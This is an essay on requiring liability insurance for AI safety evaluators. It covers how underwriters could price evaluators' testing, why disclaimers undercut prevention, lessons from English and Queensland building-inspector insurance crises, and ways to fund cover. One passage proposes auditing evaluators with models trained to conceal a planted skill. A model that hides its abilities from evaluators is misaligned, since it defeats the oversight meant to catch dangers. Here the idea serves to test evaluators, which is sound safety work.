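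Cyber insurance changes almost as quickly as AI does. Insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have come to agree on requiring a few controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. In aggregate, the pricing has mostly worked. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks hit, American cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4 percent of their premiums, partly because their policies limited or excluded the worst attacks.

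Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can price the risk of an individual AI company. According to Trout, they expect premiums to depend on facts that are easy to verify, such as a company's size and sector. Trout replies that such premiums would at least discourage companies from taking on too much risky work, and that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic protections even if they cannot price the rest of its risk.

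After a cyberattack, some insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence, so the company may never learn what went wrong. An evaluator that missed a danger would face the same pressure to keep its findings private, when other evaluators would most need to know why its test failed.

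### Reading an evaluator's file

Suppose the illustrative evaluator applies for a $5 million policy and lets the underwriter read its whole file on one test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The scope letter records what the evaluator agreed to test, on which version of the model, and who may rely on the result. If a clause caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at its $500,000 fee, the underwriter can calculate the clause's value without any history of claims, because the cap is the most a false alarm could cost. The letter's technical terms, unlike the cap, affect whether the evaluator misses a danger, and here the interests of the insurer and the public diverge. If the letter covers only an early version and rules out attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the evaluator is more likely to miss something, but it can also tell a court that it never promised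 to look further.

An evaluator's access should be a good predictor of whether it misses a danger. An evaluator that tests the version customers will get and sees the developer's own test results is more likely to find dangers than one that sends questions through the public website. But better access also raises the risk of a leak, which is easier to prove than a missed danger, so an underwriter who considered only likely claims might charge more for the better evaluation.

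The underwriter would next look at how hard the team tried to draw out the model's hidden abilities. It could count the attempts and the hours biologists spent, and check whether the team gave the model extra tools or training. I suspect this evidence would be the best guide to missed dangers. It would also be the hardest to price, since nobody knows how many hours are enough.

In a negligence claim, courts would probably compare an evaluator with its peers. If most evaluators spend 200 expert hours on a pathogen test, one that spends 500 gets little extra protection, so it would earn little discount on its premium. Trout does expect insurers to help poor performers reach their industry's standard, but underwriters may hesitate to tell evaluators how to test, because courts can hold insurers liable for the safety services they provide.

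Second review, in which a qualified colleague from outside the project checks the work before the report goes out, is a much easier case. The underwriter can verify it from names and dates. A good reviewer will notice if the team tested the wrong version or misread a result, and might notice if the test environment was connected to the internet. A court can also understand these errors, so second review should reduce both claims and harm. Baker and Swedloff report that lawyers' insurers value this kind of internal peer review more than almost anything else.

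Replication, in which another team reruns the test, protects well against false alarms. Its value against missed dangers depends on how different the second team's methods are. If an evaluator has a 2 percent chance of a costly miss and an independent team would catch half of those misses, the chance falls to 1 percent. If the second team uses the same flawed questions, the chance stays at almost 2 percent. A replication that disagrees with the original is useful, but an evaluator that published its first result anyway would have to explain that decision if it were sued.

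An underwriter can assess conflicts of interest using simple numbers, such as the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer. Some lawyers' policies exclude work for businesses in which the lawyer has a stake, and an evaluator's policy could do the same. A conflict makes a bad report look worse in court. It may also make bad reports more likely, but developers have no reason to complain about flattering reports, so the insurer would see few claims over them.

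Records help an evaluator defend its work if it was careful, but can be used against it if it was careless. Complete transcripts and dated notes would show what the evaluator did, and would let others re-examine the same answers when better methods appeared. A lawyer might still advise staff not to write down their doubts. The underwriter gains the most from records, because without them it has to trust everything else the evaluator tells it.

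Underwriters may not check an evaluator's methods before insuring it. The Cato Institute article describes how insurers often accept the answers on an application as true and look closely only at customers who later make a claim. This saves money and gives applicants a reason to be honest. But if claims against evaluators are rare, insurers would closely examine hardly any evaluators' methods.

### Would a disclaimer do as well?

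An insurer can reduce its losses by making harm less likely or by making lawsuits harder to win. The second often costs less, and Trout considers it the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail.

Suppose the model in the file poses the same $100 million danger as in the earlier example, where $400,000 of extra testing cut the chance of a miss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A lawyer offers, for $5,000, to add a disclaimer that would cut victims' chance of winning a lawsuit from 50 percent to 20 percent. The table ignores legal costs and assumes that victims who win collect the full $5 million limit.

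| | Cost of the change | Insurer's average payout | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | None | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Basic tests and disclaimer | $5,000 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Extra tests | $400,000 | $12,500 | $500,000 |
| Extra tests and disclaimer | $405,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The insurer could offer up to $30,000 off the premium for the disclaimer and $37,500 for the tests. An evaluator that cared only about money would add the disclaimer but refuse the tests. With the disclaimer in place, the tests would save the insurer only another $15,000.

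Some disclaimers in an evaluator's report help its readers. The statement "we did not test the released version" could stop a hospital from relying on a result that does not apply to the model it is buying. A statement that nobody may rely on the report for any purpose gives the hospital no useful information, but it may protect the insurer even better. A law that required evaluators to carry insurance could also require them to state the specific limits of their tests, and it could make blanket disclaimers of negligence unenforceable.

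Trout proposes stricter liability, which would leave lawyers less to argue about, and transparency rules that make failures harder to hide. In Trout's account, cyber insurers and their customers returned to preventing harm after breach-notification laws made breaches harder to hide. A duty to publish corrections might have a similar effect on evaluators.

### Cover from an insurer that does not look

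In the earlier example, a careful evaluator could prove its quality by putting $10 million at risk, because a careless one would pay four times as much on average. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) shows formally why this may fail when an insurer provides the money.

Suppose both evaluators have only $3 million, and each has the same chance of a costly miss as before. If each promises to pay $3 million for a miss from its own assets, the promise costs the careful evaluator $15,000 on average and the careless one $60,000. The promise is informative because of this $45,000 difference.

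Now an insurer adds $27 million to each promise, bringing it to $30 million, and charges both evaluators the same premium without inspecting either. Each evaluator still risks only its own $3 million, so the difference in their expected costs is still $45,000. If the insurer inspected them and charged each the expected cost of covering its misses, the premiums would be $135,000 and $540,000. The total difference, including the original $45,000, would grow to $450,000.

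In Bauer's general result, the widest possible range of job sizes over which one guarantee can separate competent firms from incompetent ones is proportional to W + (1 + λ)qK. W is the firm's own capital, K is the most the insurer will pay, λ is the insurer's markup, and q is the chance that the insurer's inspection reveals how good the firm is. Without inspection, q is zero and K drops out. With no markup, the sum for these evaluators is $3 million without inspection, $16.5 million if inspection works half the time, and $30 million if it always works.

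More cover from an insurer that does not inspect firms can still shift the range of jobs on which a guarantee is worthwhile toward larger ones. If the insurer charges the whole profession one rate, competent firms subsidize incompetent ones, and a guarantee stops being worthwhile on small jobs. With Bauer's illustrative numbers, which are not estimates, a competent firm keeps 49 percent of the gain from offering a guarantee when the insurer does not inspect and 97 percent when inspection is perfect.

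The model also predicts that an insurer left to itself will choose not to inspect, because inspection costs money and would stop the insurer from profiting by overcharging competent firms. Ben-Shahar and Logue would answer that a rival could win those firms by inspecting them and offering a fair price. Bauer's model excludes such a rival because it takes the insurer's pricing method as given. The prediction is therefore most convincing where few insurers compete, as seems likely in the market for insuring AI evaluators.

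Bauer models professional practices, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, that use AI and promise to pay if their staff fail to catch its mistakes. Their clients can collect on that guarantee, but people harmed by an evaluator's mistake may have no contract with it and may lose in court. The result applies best to readers like the hospital, if the evaluator has promised to compensate them. They should ask whether the insurer has examined the evaluator, as well as how large the policy is.

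Bauer wants a standard for documenting and disclosing insurers' inspections, so that firms could pay for a thorough one and show it to clients. The drawback in the model is that clients learn less from the firm's own guarantee once they know what the insurer found. This would hardly matter for an evaluator, since its readers want to know whether the testing was good and would not mind learning that from the insurer.

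### Pricing without claims

An underwriter with no claims to study can still use rough measures of risk, such as the evaluator's income, the number of models it tests and whether it runs cyberattack tests on its own computers. It can also ask better questions about the evaluator's methods. *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, a checklist from the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggests asking how professionals check AI output and whether a person always reviews important work. Evaluators that use AI to score a model's answers are likely to be asked both questions.

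The checklist also reveals a possible gap in cover. Indemnity policies commonly exclude losses where the policyholder has signed away its right to recover from a supplier, and most AI suppliers limit their liability. An evaluator might therefore be uninsured if its AI scorer overlooked a dangerous answer.

Insurers that exclude AI from coverage will not need to ask about evaluators' methods. Phillips (2026) complains in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that other insurers avoid mentioning AI in their policies at all.

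A more direct approach would be to test the evaluators. Trout points out that people can stress-test an AI system cheaply, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. A developer could train a harmless skill into a model, teach the model to conceal it, and give the model to evaluators without telling them what to look for. If each evaluator had to find the skill in at least 14 of 20 such models, one that normally finds 80 percent of hidden skills would pass 91 percent of the time, and one that finds half would pass 6 percent of the time. The better evaluator would be about sixteen times as likely to pass, whereas in the earlier example a careful evaluator was only about twice as likely as a careless one to have a clean ten-year claims record.

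At $10,000 a model, the exam would cost $200,000 for each evaluator, more than two years of premiums at $75,000 a year. An insurer would not pay that much to price a $5 million policy. A mutual might, if it could reuse the models and spread the cost of building them across its members, though evaluators would soon start sharing the answers. A government or a donor could also pay for the exam and publish the results.

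Evaluators would know they were being tested and would assign their best people. A skill that engineers planted may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in ordinary training, and engineers can only plant skills that somebody has already thought of. In Trout's case studies, insurers priced recognized dangers fairly well, even with little data, but the September 11 attacks and the pandemic's business closures took them by surprise.

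## Whether small and nonprofit evaluators could meet the requirement

England once had an insurance rule much like the one proposed for evaluators. Since the 1980s, builders there have been able to hire a private company, until recently called an approved inspector, instead of having the local council check their work. The UK government (2017) explained in a circular letter that these companies had to carry minister-approved insurance because they lacked the financial strength of councils, which are permanent public bodies.

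### English building inspectors after Grenfell

The rule caused little trouble until a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block with combustible cladding, killed 72 people in 2017. Insurers then began to leave the construction market. By 2019 only two brokers could arrange approved cover, and one of them, Howden, had lost its insurer. Howden's clients included 15 of the 95 approved inspectors, according to Inside Housing's *12,000 projects at risk* (2019).

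Aedis Regulatory Services was one of the 15. Its policy expired at the end of May 2019, the other broker turned it down, and it filed for liquidation in July. Aedis was inspecting about 12,000 projects, which its managing director put at 5 percent of the industry. Its staff fell from 120 to eight. Insurance Times reported a trade body's forecast that all 15 firms would stop work by the end of October. *Cancellation (Reversion) applications*, advice from London's Haringey Council to stranded homeowners, names Aedis, GSA and Head Projects as firms that could not get cover.

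Councils had to take over any work that had already started, but they could do so only after the inspector had formally canceled its role, and failing companies often did not do this. An official at the councils' building control body told Inside Housing that construction was continuing and that, as far as he knew, "nobody's inspecting it." Many departing inspectors left no records, so councils had to start the checks again.

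An evaluator that lost its insurance halfway through an audit would leave a similar gap, but no public body would have to fill it. A developer facing the yearly deadline in Illinois would have to find another auditor quickly. The old evaluator's files would also be hard to transfer, since they could contain the developer's secrets and the questions that got a model to help with a weapon. A rule for evaluators would therefore need a plan for the records and a grace period. The English inspectors' registration body allowed 56 days after a policy expired, which was not enough for Aedis.

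The UK government relaxed the rule in November 2019. Its *Criteria for schemes of insurance for approved inspectors* (2019) still required inspectors to have cover of £5 million for each injury claim, £1 million for any other claim and £15 million for the year. But it allowed a policy to exclude buildings over 18 meters tall or with certain types of cladding, if the inspector did not work on them.

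This lasted less than three years. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Building Safety Act 2022 (Consequential Amendments) (Approved Inspectors)* (2022) explains that the provider of the approved scheme was about to withdraw it, which would have left inspectors unable to comply. England and Wales both stopped requiring an approved scheme in July 2022. England's current rules, in the Building Safety Regulator's *Professional conduct rules for registered building control approvers*, require "adequate insurance" but do not specify an amount.

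Inspectors could still buy insurance, but it no longer covered much of the risk that had frightened insurers. *Approved Inspectors Professional Indemnity Scheme Update 2022* (Griffiths & Armour, 2022) sets out the surviving broker's new terms. The limit now applied to the whole year instead of to each claim, and defense costs came out of it. The broker expected insurers to offer at least £1 million a year for fire-safety claims, but the policy would not pay for fire-safety claims over work done before it began. These policies are claims-made, meaning they cover only claims made while they are in force. People in a tower approved in 2015 could therefore no longer count on the inspector's insurance if they found a fire defect in 2023.

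Insurers had some reason for this, since Griffiths & Armour's *Approved Inspectors Information Alert* mentions very large fire-safety claims against approved inspectors. But the council's own inspectors had checked Grenfell itself. Similarly, after a first AI disaster, insurers would probably withdraw cover for old tests from the whole field, including from evaluators that had never seen the model involved.

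### Australia's cladding exclusions

Queensland had an even stricter rule, which required private building certifiers to hold indemnity insurance with no exclusions. PwC's *Strengthening the professional indemnity insurance environment for building industry professionals in Queensland* (2019) surveyed certifiers and found that premiums had roughly doubled for small firms and more than tripled for large ones. Brokers put the average price of a policy without exclusions at A$100,000, compared with A$20,000 for one with exclusions. The respondents were probably not a representative sample, but their accounts are consistent with later events.

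*NSW, Queensland relax PI conditions for surveyors* (2019) reports that the last insurer selling policies without a cladding exclusion left the Australian market that July. New South Wales and Queensland let certifiers work under policies with the exclusion, and Victoria did the same from August 12, according to the Victorian Building Authority's *VBA to accept professional indemnity insurance with exclusions* (2019). The New South Wales minister said the concession would last no more than a year. Queensland called its exemption temporary, but the Queensland Government's *Professional indemnity insurance for building industry* shows that it now runs until June 30, 2027, almost eight years after it began.

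Queensland banned combustible cladding on new buildings at the same time, so they would at least not add to the uninsured risk. A legislature that let evaluators' insurers exclude catastrophes could likewise directly limit the release of the most dangerous models.

The exemption kept certifiers in business but changed the work they took on. In a later review for the state, PwC found that the number of licenses had steadied, but more certifiers were working on houses and fewer on larger, more complex buildings. Evaluators might make the same choice. If insurance for pathogen tests were expensive, a sensible business would stop doing them and keep auditing paperwork.

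More encouragingly, a forensic engineer in Queensland whose policy excluded cladding claims negotiated an exception for investigating cladding on existing buildings. The insurer evidently saw a difference between choosing a dangerous material and examining one somebody else had chosen. An evaluator could cite this precedent when asking an insurer to exempt the testing of other companies' models from an AI exclusion.

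### A minimum that people can meet

Other professions in the same market had much less trouble. Queensland's architects also had to be insured to register, and PwC found that their premiums rose by an average of 15 to 45 percent, depending on firm size. Insurers did not yet expect the same losses from architects, and at least ten still sold them cover.

The Queensland Government's *Insurance for building consultants* requires consultants who want to join the state's list for public building work to have cover of at least A$1 million per claim, with a retention of no more than A$50,000. The state may accept a higher retention from a firm whose assets justify it, which is a sensible way to combine an insurance rule with a capital rule.

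Professional firms in the United States and Australia routinely buy cover with a limit of that size. A similar minimum for evaluators, with wording that covers leaks and models that escape from tests, looks achievable. Cover for dangers that an evaluator misses would be harder to get, because insurers are as wary of AI as they were of cladding in 2019.

### What it would cost

The table compares three annual incomes: METR's in 2024, the illustrative evaluator's, and the $1 million of a university group or new company. The lower price for a $5 million policy is the earlier estimate for fifty evaluators whose claims are independent. The higher prices are 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, the rate Trout heard insurers might charge developers for catastrophe cover. That rate may be too high for an evaluator.

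| Requirement | $13.6 million income | $5 million income | $1 million income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million policy at $75,000 a year | 0.6% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| $5 million policy at $300,000 to $500,000 a year | 2.2% to 3.7% | 6% to 10% | 30% to 50% |
| $15 million policy at $900,000 to $1.5 million a year | 6.6% to 11% | 18% to 30% | 90% to 150% |
| $500,000 reserve, set aside once | 3.7% | 10% | 50% |

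An evaluator with $5 million of income and a 10 percent surplus could afford the cheapest policy, but a policy priced in the middle range would take most or all of that surplus. The smallest group might be able to pay $75,000 if a grant allowed for it, but it could not pay $300,000. It would also have to save half a year's income to build the reserve.

Nonprofits that charge developers nothing would find the premium hardest to justify because they have no fee to add it to. They would probably stay open and keep testing models and publishing the results, but they would stop signing reports that other people have a legal right to rely on. That would be a loss, because an evaluator that takes no money from developers has the least reason to favor them.

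A university has assets worth suing for, so its lawyers may tell a small laboratory not to sign an audit even if the laboratory can afford the premium. The laboratory's researchers could still advise an evaluator that did sign.

New evaluators would struggle to get a first policy because insurers would have no record on which to judge them, and they couldn't build one without insurance. The brokers PwC spoke to in June 2019 knew of no insurer offering new clients cover without a cladding exclusion, although some existing clients could renew. For Queensland's engineers, start-up costs and premiums were the main barrier to entering the profession.

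### Would big firms take over?

Large accounting and certification companies could meet any of the requirements in the table, and they already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what the Illinois audit requires. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, people who can get around a model's safeguards, and secure computers.

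A big firm could buy that expertise, since METR's entire payroll would be a small expense for a global accounting firm. English building control shows that specialists do move for money. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which reviewed the system after the Grenfell inquiry, heard that councils were losing newly trained inspectors to better-paying private companies. Those inspectors stayed in the industry but left the organizations whose job was to protect the public. Some evaluation staff would refuse to make the same move because they chose a nonprofit to be free of developers' money.

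Size and insurance would not make the big firms independent either. England's private inspectors had approved insurance for more than two decades, and the panel still concluded that letting builders choose their own inspector had encouraged low fees and light inspections. Accounting firms would have another reason to be lenient, because they sell tax and consulting services to the companies they might audit.

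Fewer evaluators would also mean fewer ways of testing AI systems for danger. If five small groups with different methods became one department using one set of questions, a flaw in the questions would go unnoticed for longer.

### Making cover cheaper

A legislature could scale the required limit to the evaluator's fee. If the limit were ten times the fee, a $500,000 test would need $5 million of cover and a $50,000 test would need $500,000. The evaluator would pay the smaller premium itself and so would not be indebted to anyone else. But a test with a lower fee does not necessarily involve less potential harm. A $500,000 limit would cover 2.5 percent of a $20 million award, and a developer could reduce its victims' protection by paying for a cheaper test. An evaluator that worked for free would need no cover, so the rule would have to use the cost of the testing instead of the fee.

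Scaling to firm size works better for the retention. The 2019 English criteria capped it at £10,000 for inspectors with annual turnover of £100,000 or less, £12,500 for turnover up to £200,000, and 2.5 percent of the sum insured for larger firms. For larger firms, the insurer had to pay the victim in full and then collect the retention from the inspector. This rule still leaves the evaluator with the retention to lose, but it fixes a weakness of the American policies described earlier, under which an insurer can refuse to pay until a bankrupt evaluator has paid its part.

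Evaluators could also pool their risks in a mutual. If thirty evaluators each contributed $75,000 a year, the mutual would collect $2.25 million, less than half of one $5 million claim. To pay two such claims in its first year without reinsurance, it would need another $7.75 million, or about $258,000 from each member. The illustrative evaluator could afford that, but a group with $1 million of income probably could not.

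A mutual would leave evaluators independent of developers, provided developers did not supply the starting capital. Each member would risk losing its contribution and its membership, and the other members would have a reason to check its work because they would share the cost of claims against it. They would also have a reason to keep its mistakes quiet, since a public scandal could bring claims against all of them. The mutual's rules should therefore require members to publish corrections.

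Buying one group policy from an outside insurer would need less capital, but every member would depend on that insurer's decisions. All 15 English inspectors insured through Howden were in danger when one insurer left. Griffiths & Armour kept its own scheme going by bringing in more insurers, each taking a smaller share. A group of evaluators should also spread its policy across several insurers, and give each member its own limit so that large claims against one member do not use up everyone else's cover.

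### Backing from a richer organization

A charitable foundation could guarantee payment of an evaluator's damages. If it guaranteed $5 million for each of ten evaluators, and each had a 1 percent chance of a full claim in any year, the guarantee would cost an average of $500,000 a year. Insurance at Trout's prices would cost $3 million to $5 million. The foundation would save money in most years but could owe up to $50 million in a single year, so it would need either enough assets to cover that amount or a cap on its total payments.

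A foundation's guarantee to pay claims would not make the evaluator dependent on developers, unless the foundation owned shares in them. The evaluator would still have something to lose, because one that lives on grants, as METR did in 2024, could lose most of its income if a disappointed funder withdrew. Funders also know the people they support better than an insurer would. The guarantee would need to be a binding contract that victims could enforce, because a foundation might otherwise reconsider its promise after a disaster. It should also let the evaluator admit a mistake without the foundation's permission.

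An evaluator without cover could instead work under a larger licensed firm, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The larger firm would sign the report, buy the insurance and recover the cost from the evaluator's fee. If the evaluator's fee for a pathogen test were $500,000 and the larger firm kept a tenth for insurance, the evaluator would give up $50,000, less than the price of the cheapest policy in the table. The evaluator's own money would still be at risk if the larger firm could recover a loss from it.

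Here the larger firm is the threat to independence, because it wants the developer to hire it again and could soften or omit the evaluator's conclusion. A contract could give the evaluator the right to send its unedited findings to the developer's board and the government. This arrangement is probably the easiest to set up for a small group that wants to test models but not run a business.

The state could also cover evaluators' liability, as the EU allows its members to do for the bodies that assess high-risk AI. Taxpayers would pay, and the evaluator would not depend on developers, but it could come under pressure from a government that wanted to use the model itself. If the state paid everything, the evaluator would have little to lose except its license. It would have more at stake if it had to insure the first $1 million itself and stood to lose the state's protection for ignoring its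 approved testing plan.

In England, councils had to take over buildings whenever a private inspector failed, but they lacked the money to do it. The 2026 panel found that this work was straining a system already about 2,000 inspectors short. A state that promised to indemnify evaluators would need to set aside a fund, or each failure would take money from other public services.

### A levy on developers

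Developers benefit from credible evaluation and could pay for the cover through a compulsory levy. Insuring thirty evaluators at $75,000 each would cost six developers $375,000 each. At the $545,000 price estimated earlier for policies that a single flaw could trigger at the same time, each developer would owe about $2.7 million. That is about 0.16 percent of average annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion over three years.

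A levy need not compromise evaluators' independence if a public body collects the money and divides it by a fixed rule, because no developer could then reward a friendly evaluator or punish a strict one. The English panel recommends something similar for building control, with builders paying set fees, an independent body deciding who inspects each project, and the income reserved for inspection. In its initial response, the UK government accepted the panel's general diagnosis. A levy on AI developers that paid only for insurance would solve the problem of affording it, but developers could still choose their evaluators, so the conflict of interest would remain.

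If the levy paid every evaluator's whole premium, a careful evaluator would gain nothing from being charged less, which was the weakness of Michigan's old fuel tank fund. A fixed payment avoids this. If each evaluator received $75,000 toward its cover, one whose insurer charged $60,000 could spend the other $15,000 on testing, while one whose insurer charged $150,000 would have to pay the remaining $75,000 itself. Evaluators that charge no fees should receive the same payment, since they would otherwise be the first to leave.

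Insurance funded by the levy seems the best of the remedies for nonprofits, though it needs legislation and insurers willing to sell the policies. Developers would object that the levy covers claims they might bring against evaluators over false alarms. The policies could exclude those claims, since a developer can agree terms with its own evaluator.

### Evaluators that nobody will insure

Some people would say that an evaluator unable to get any cover should not certify anything, because insurers have assessed its work and refused to insure it. Some evidence supports this. While Aedis was failing, another of Howden's former clients told Insurance Times that it had found cover with Griffiths & Armour because its risk was low. PwC also reported that some Queensland certifiers had responded to the pressure by improving their risk management and doing more peer review.

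A refusal is weaker evidence that an evaluator is careless when insurers are also refusing many careful ones. If insurers turn away half of careless evaluators and one careful evaluator in twenty, a refusal multiplies the odds that an evaluator is careless by ten. If they turn away 90 percent of the careless and 80 percent of the careful, a refusal barely changes those odds. Queensland in 2019 looked more like the second case. PwC found that insurers made little distinction between certifiers who had worked with combustible panels and those who had not.

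When an evaluator is refused cover, a regulator could check whether comparable evaluators had found it. If most had, the regulator would have good reason to keep the refused evaluator from certifying until it had shown an insurer or an expert panel what had changed. If nearly all had been refused, the regulator should suspend the insurance rule for a fixed period and say publicly which losses nobody was covering.

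A stronger version of the objection doesn't depend on insurers' judgment. A hospital that relies on a signed certificate may care more about whether anyone will pay for a mistake than about why the evaluator has no cover. This is a fair reason to keep uninsured groups from signing certificates, but not to stop them from testing. They could publish their findings and state clearly that they have no insurance, or give the findings to an insured evaluator willing to sign.
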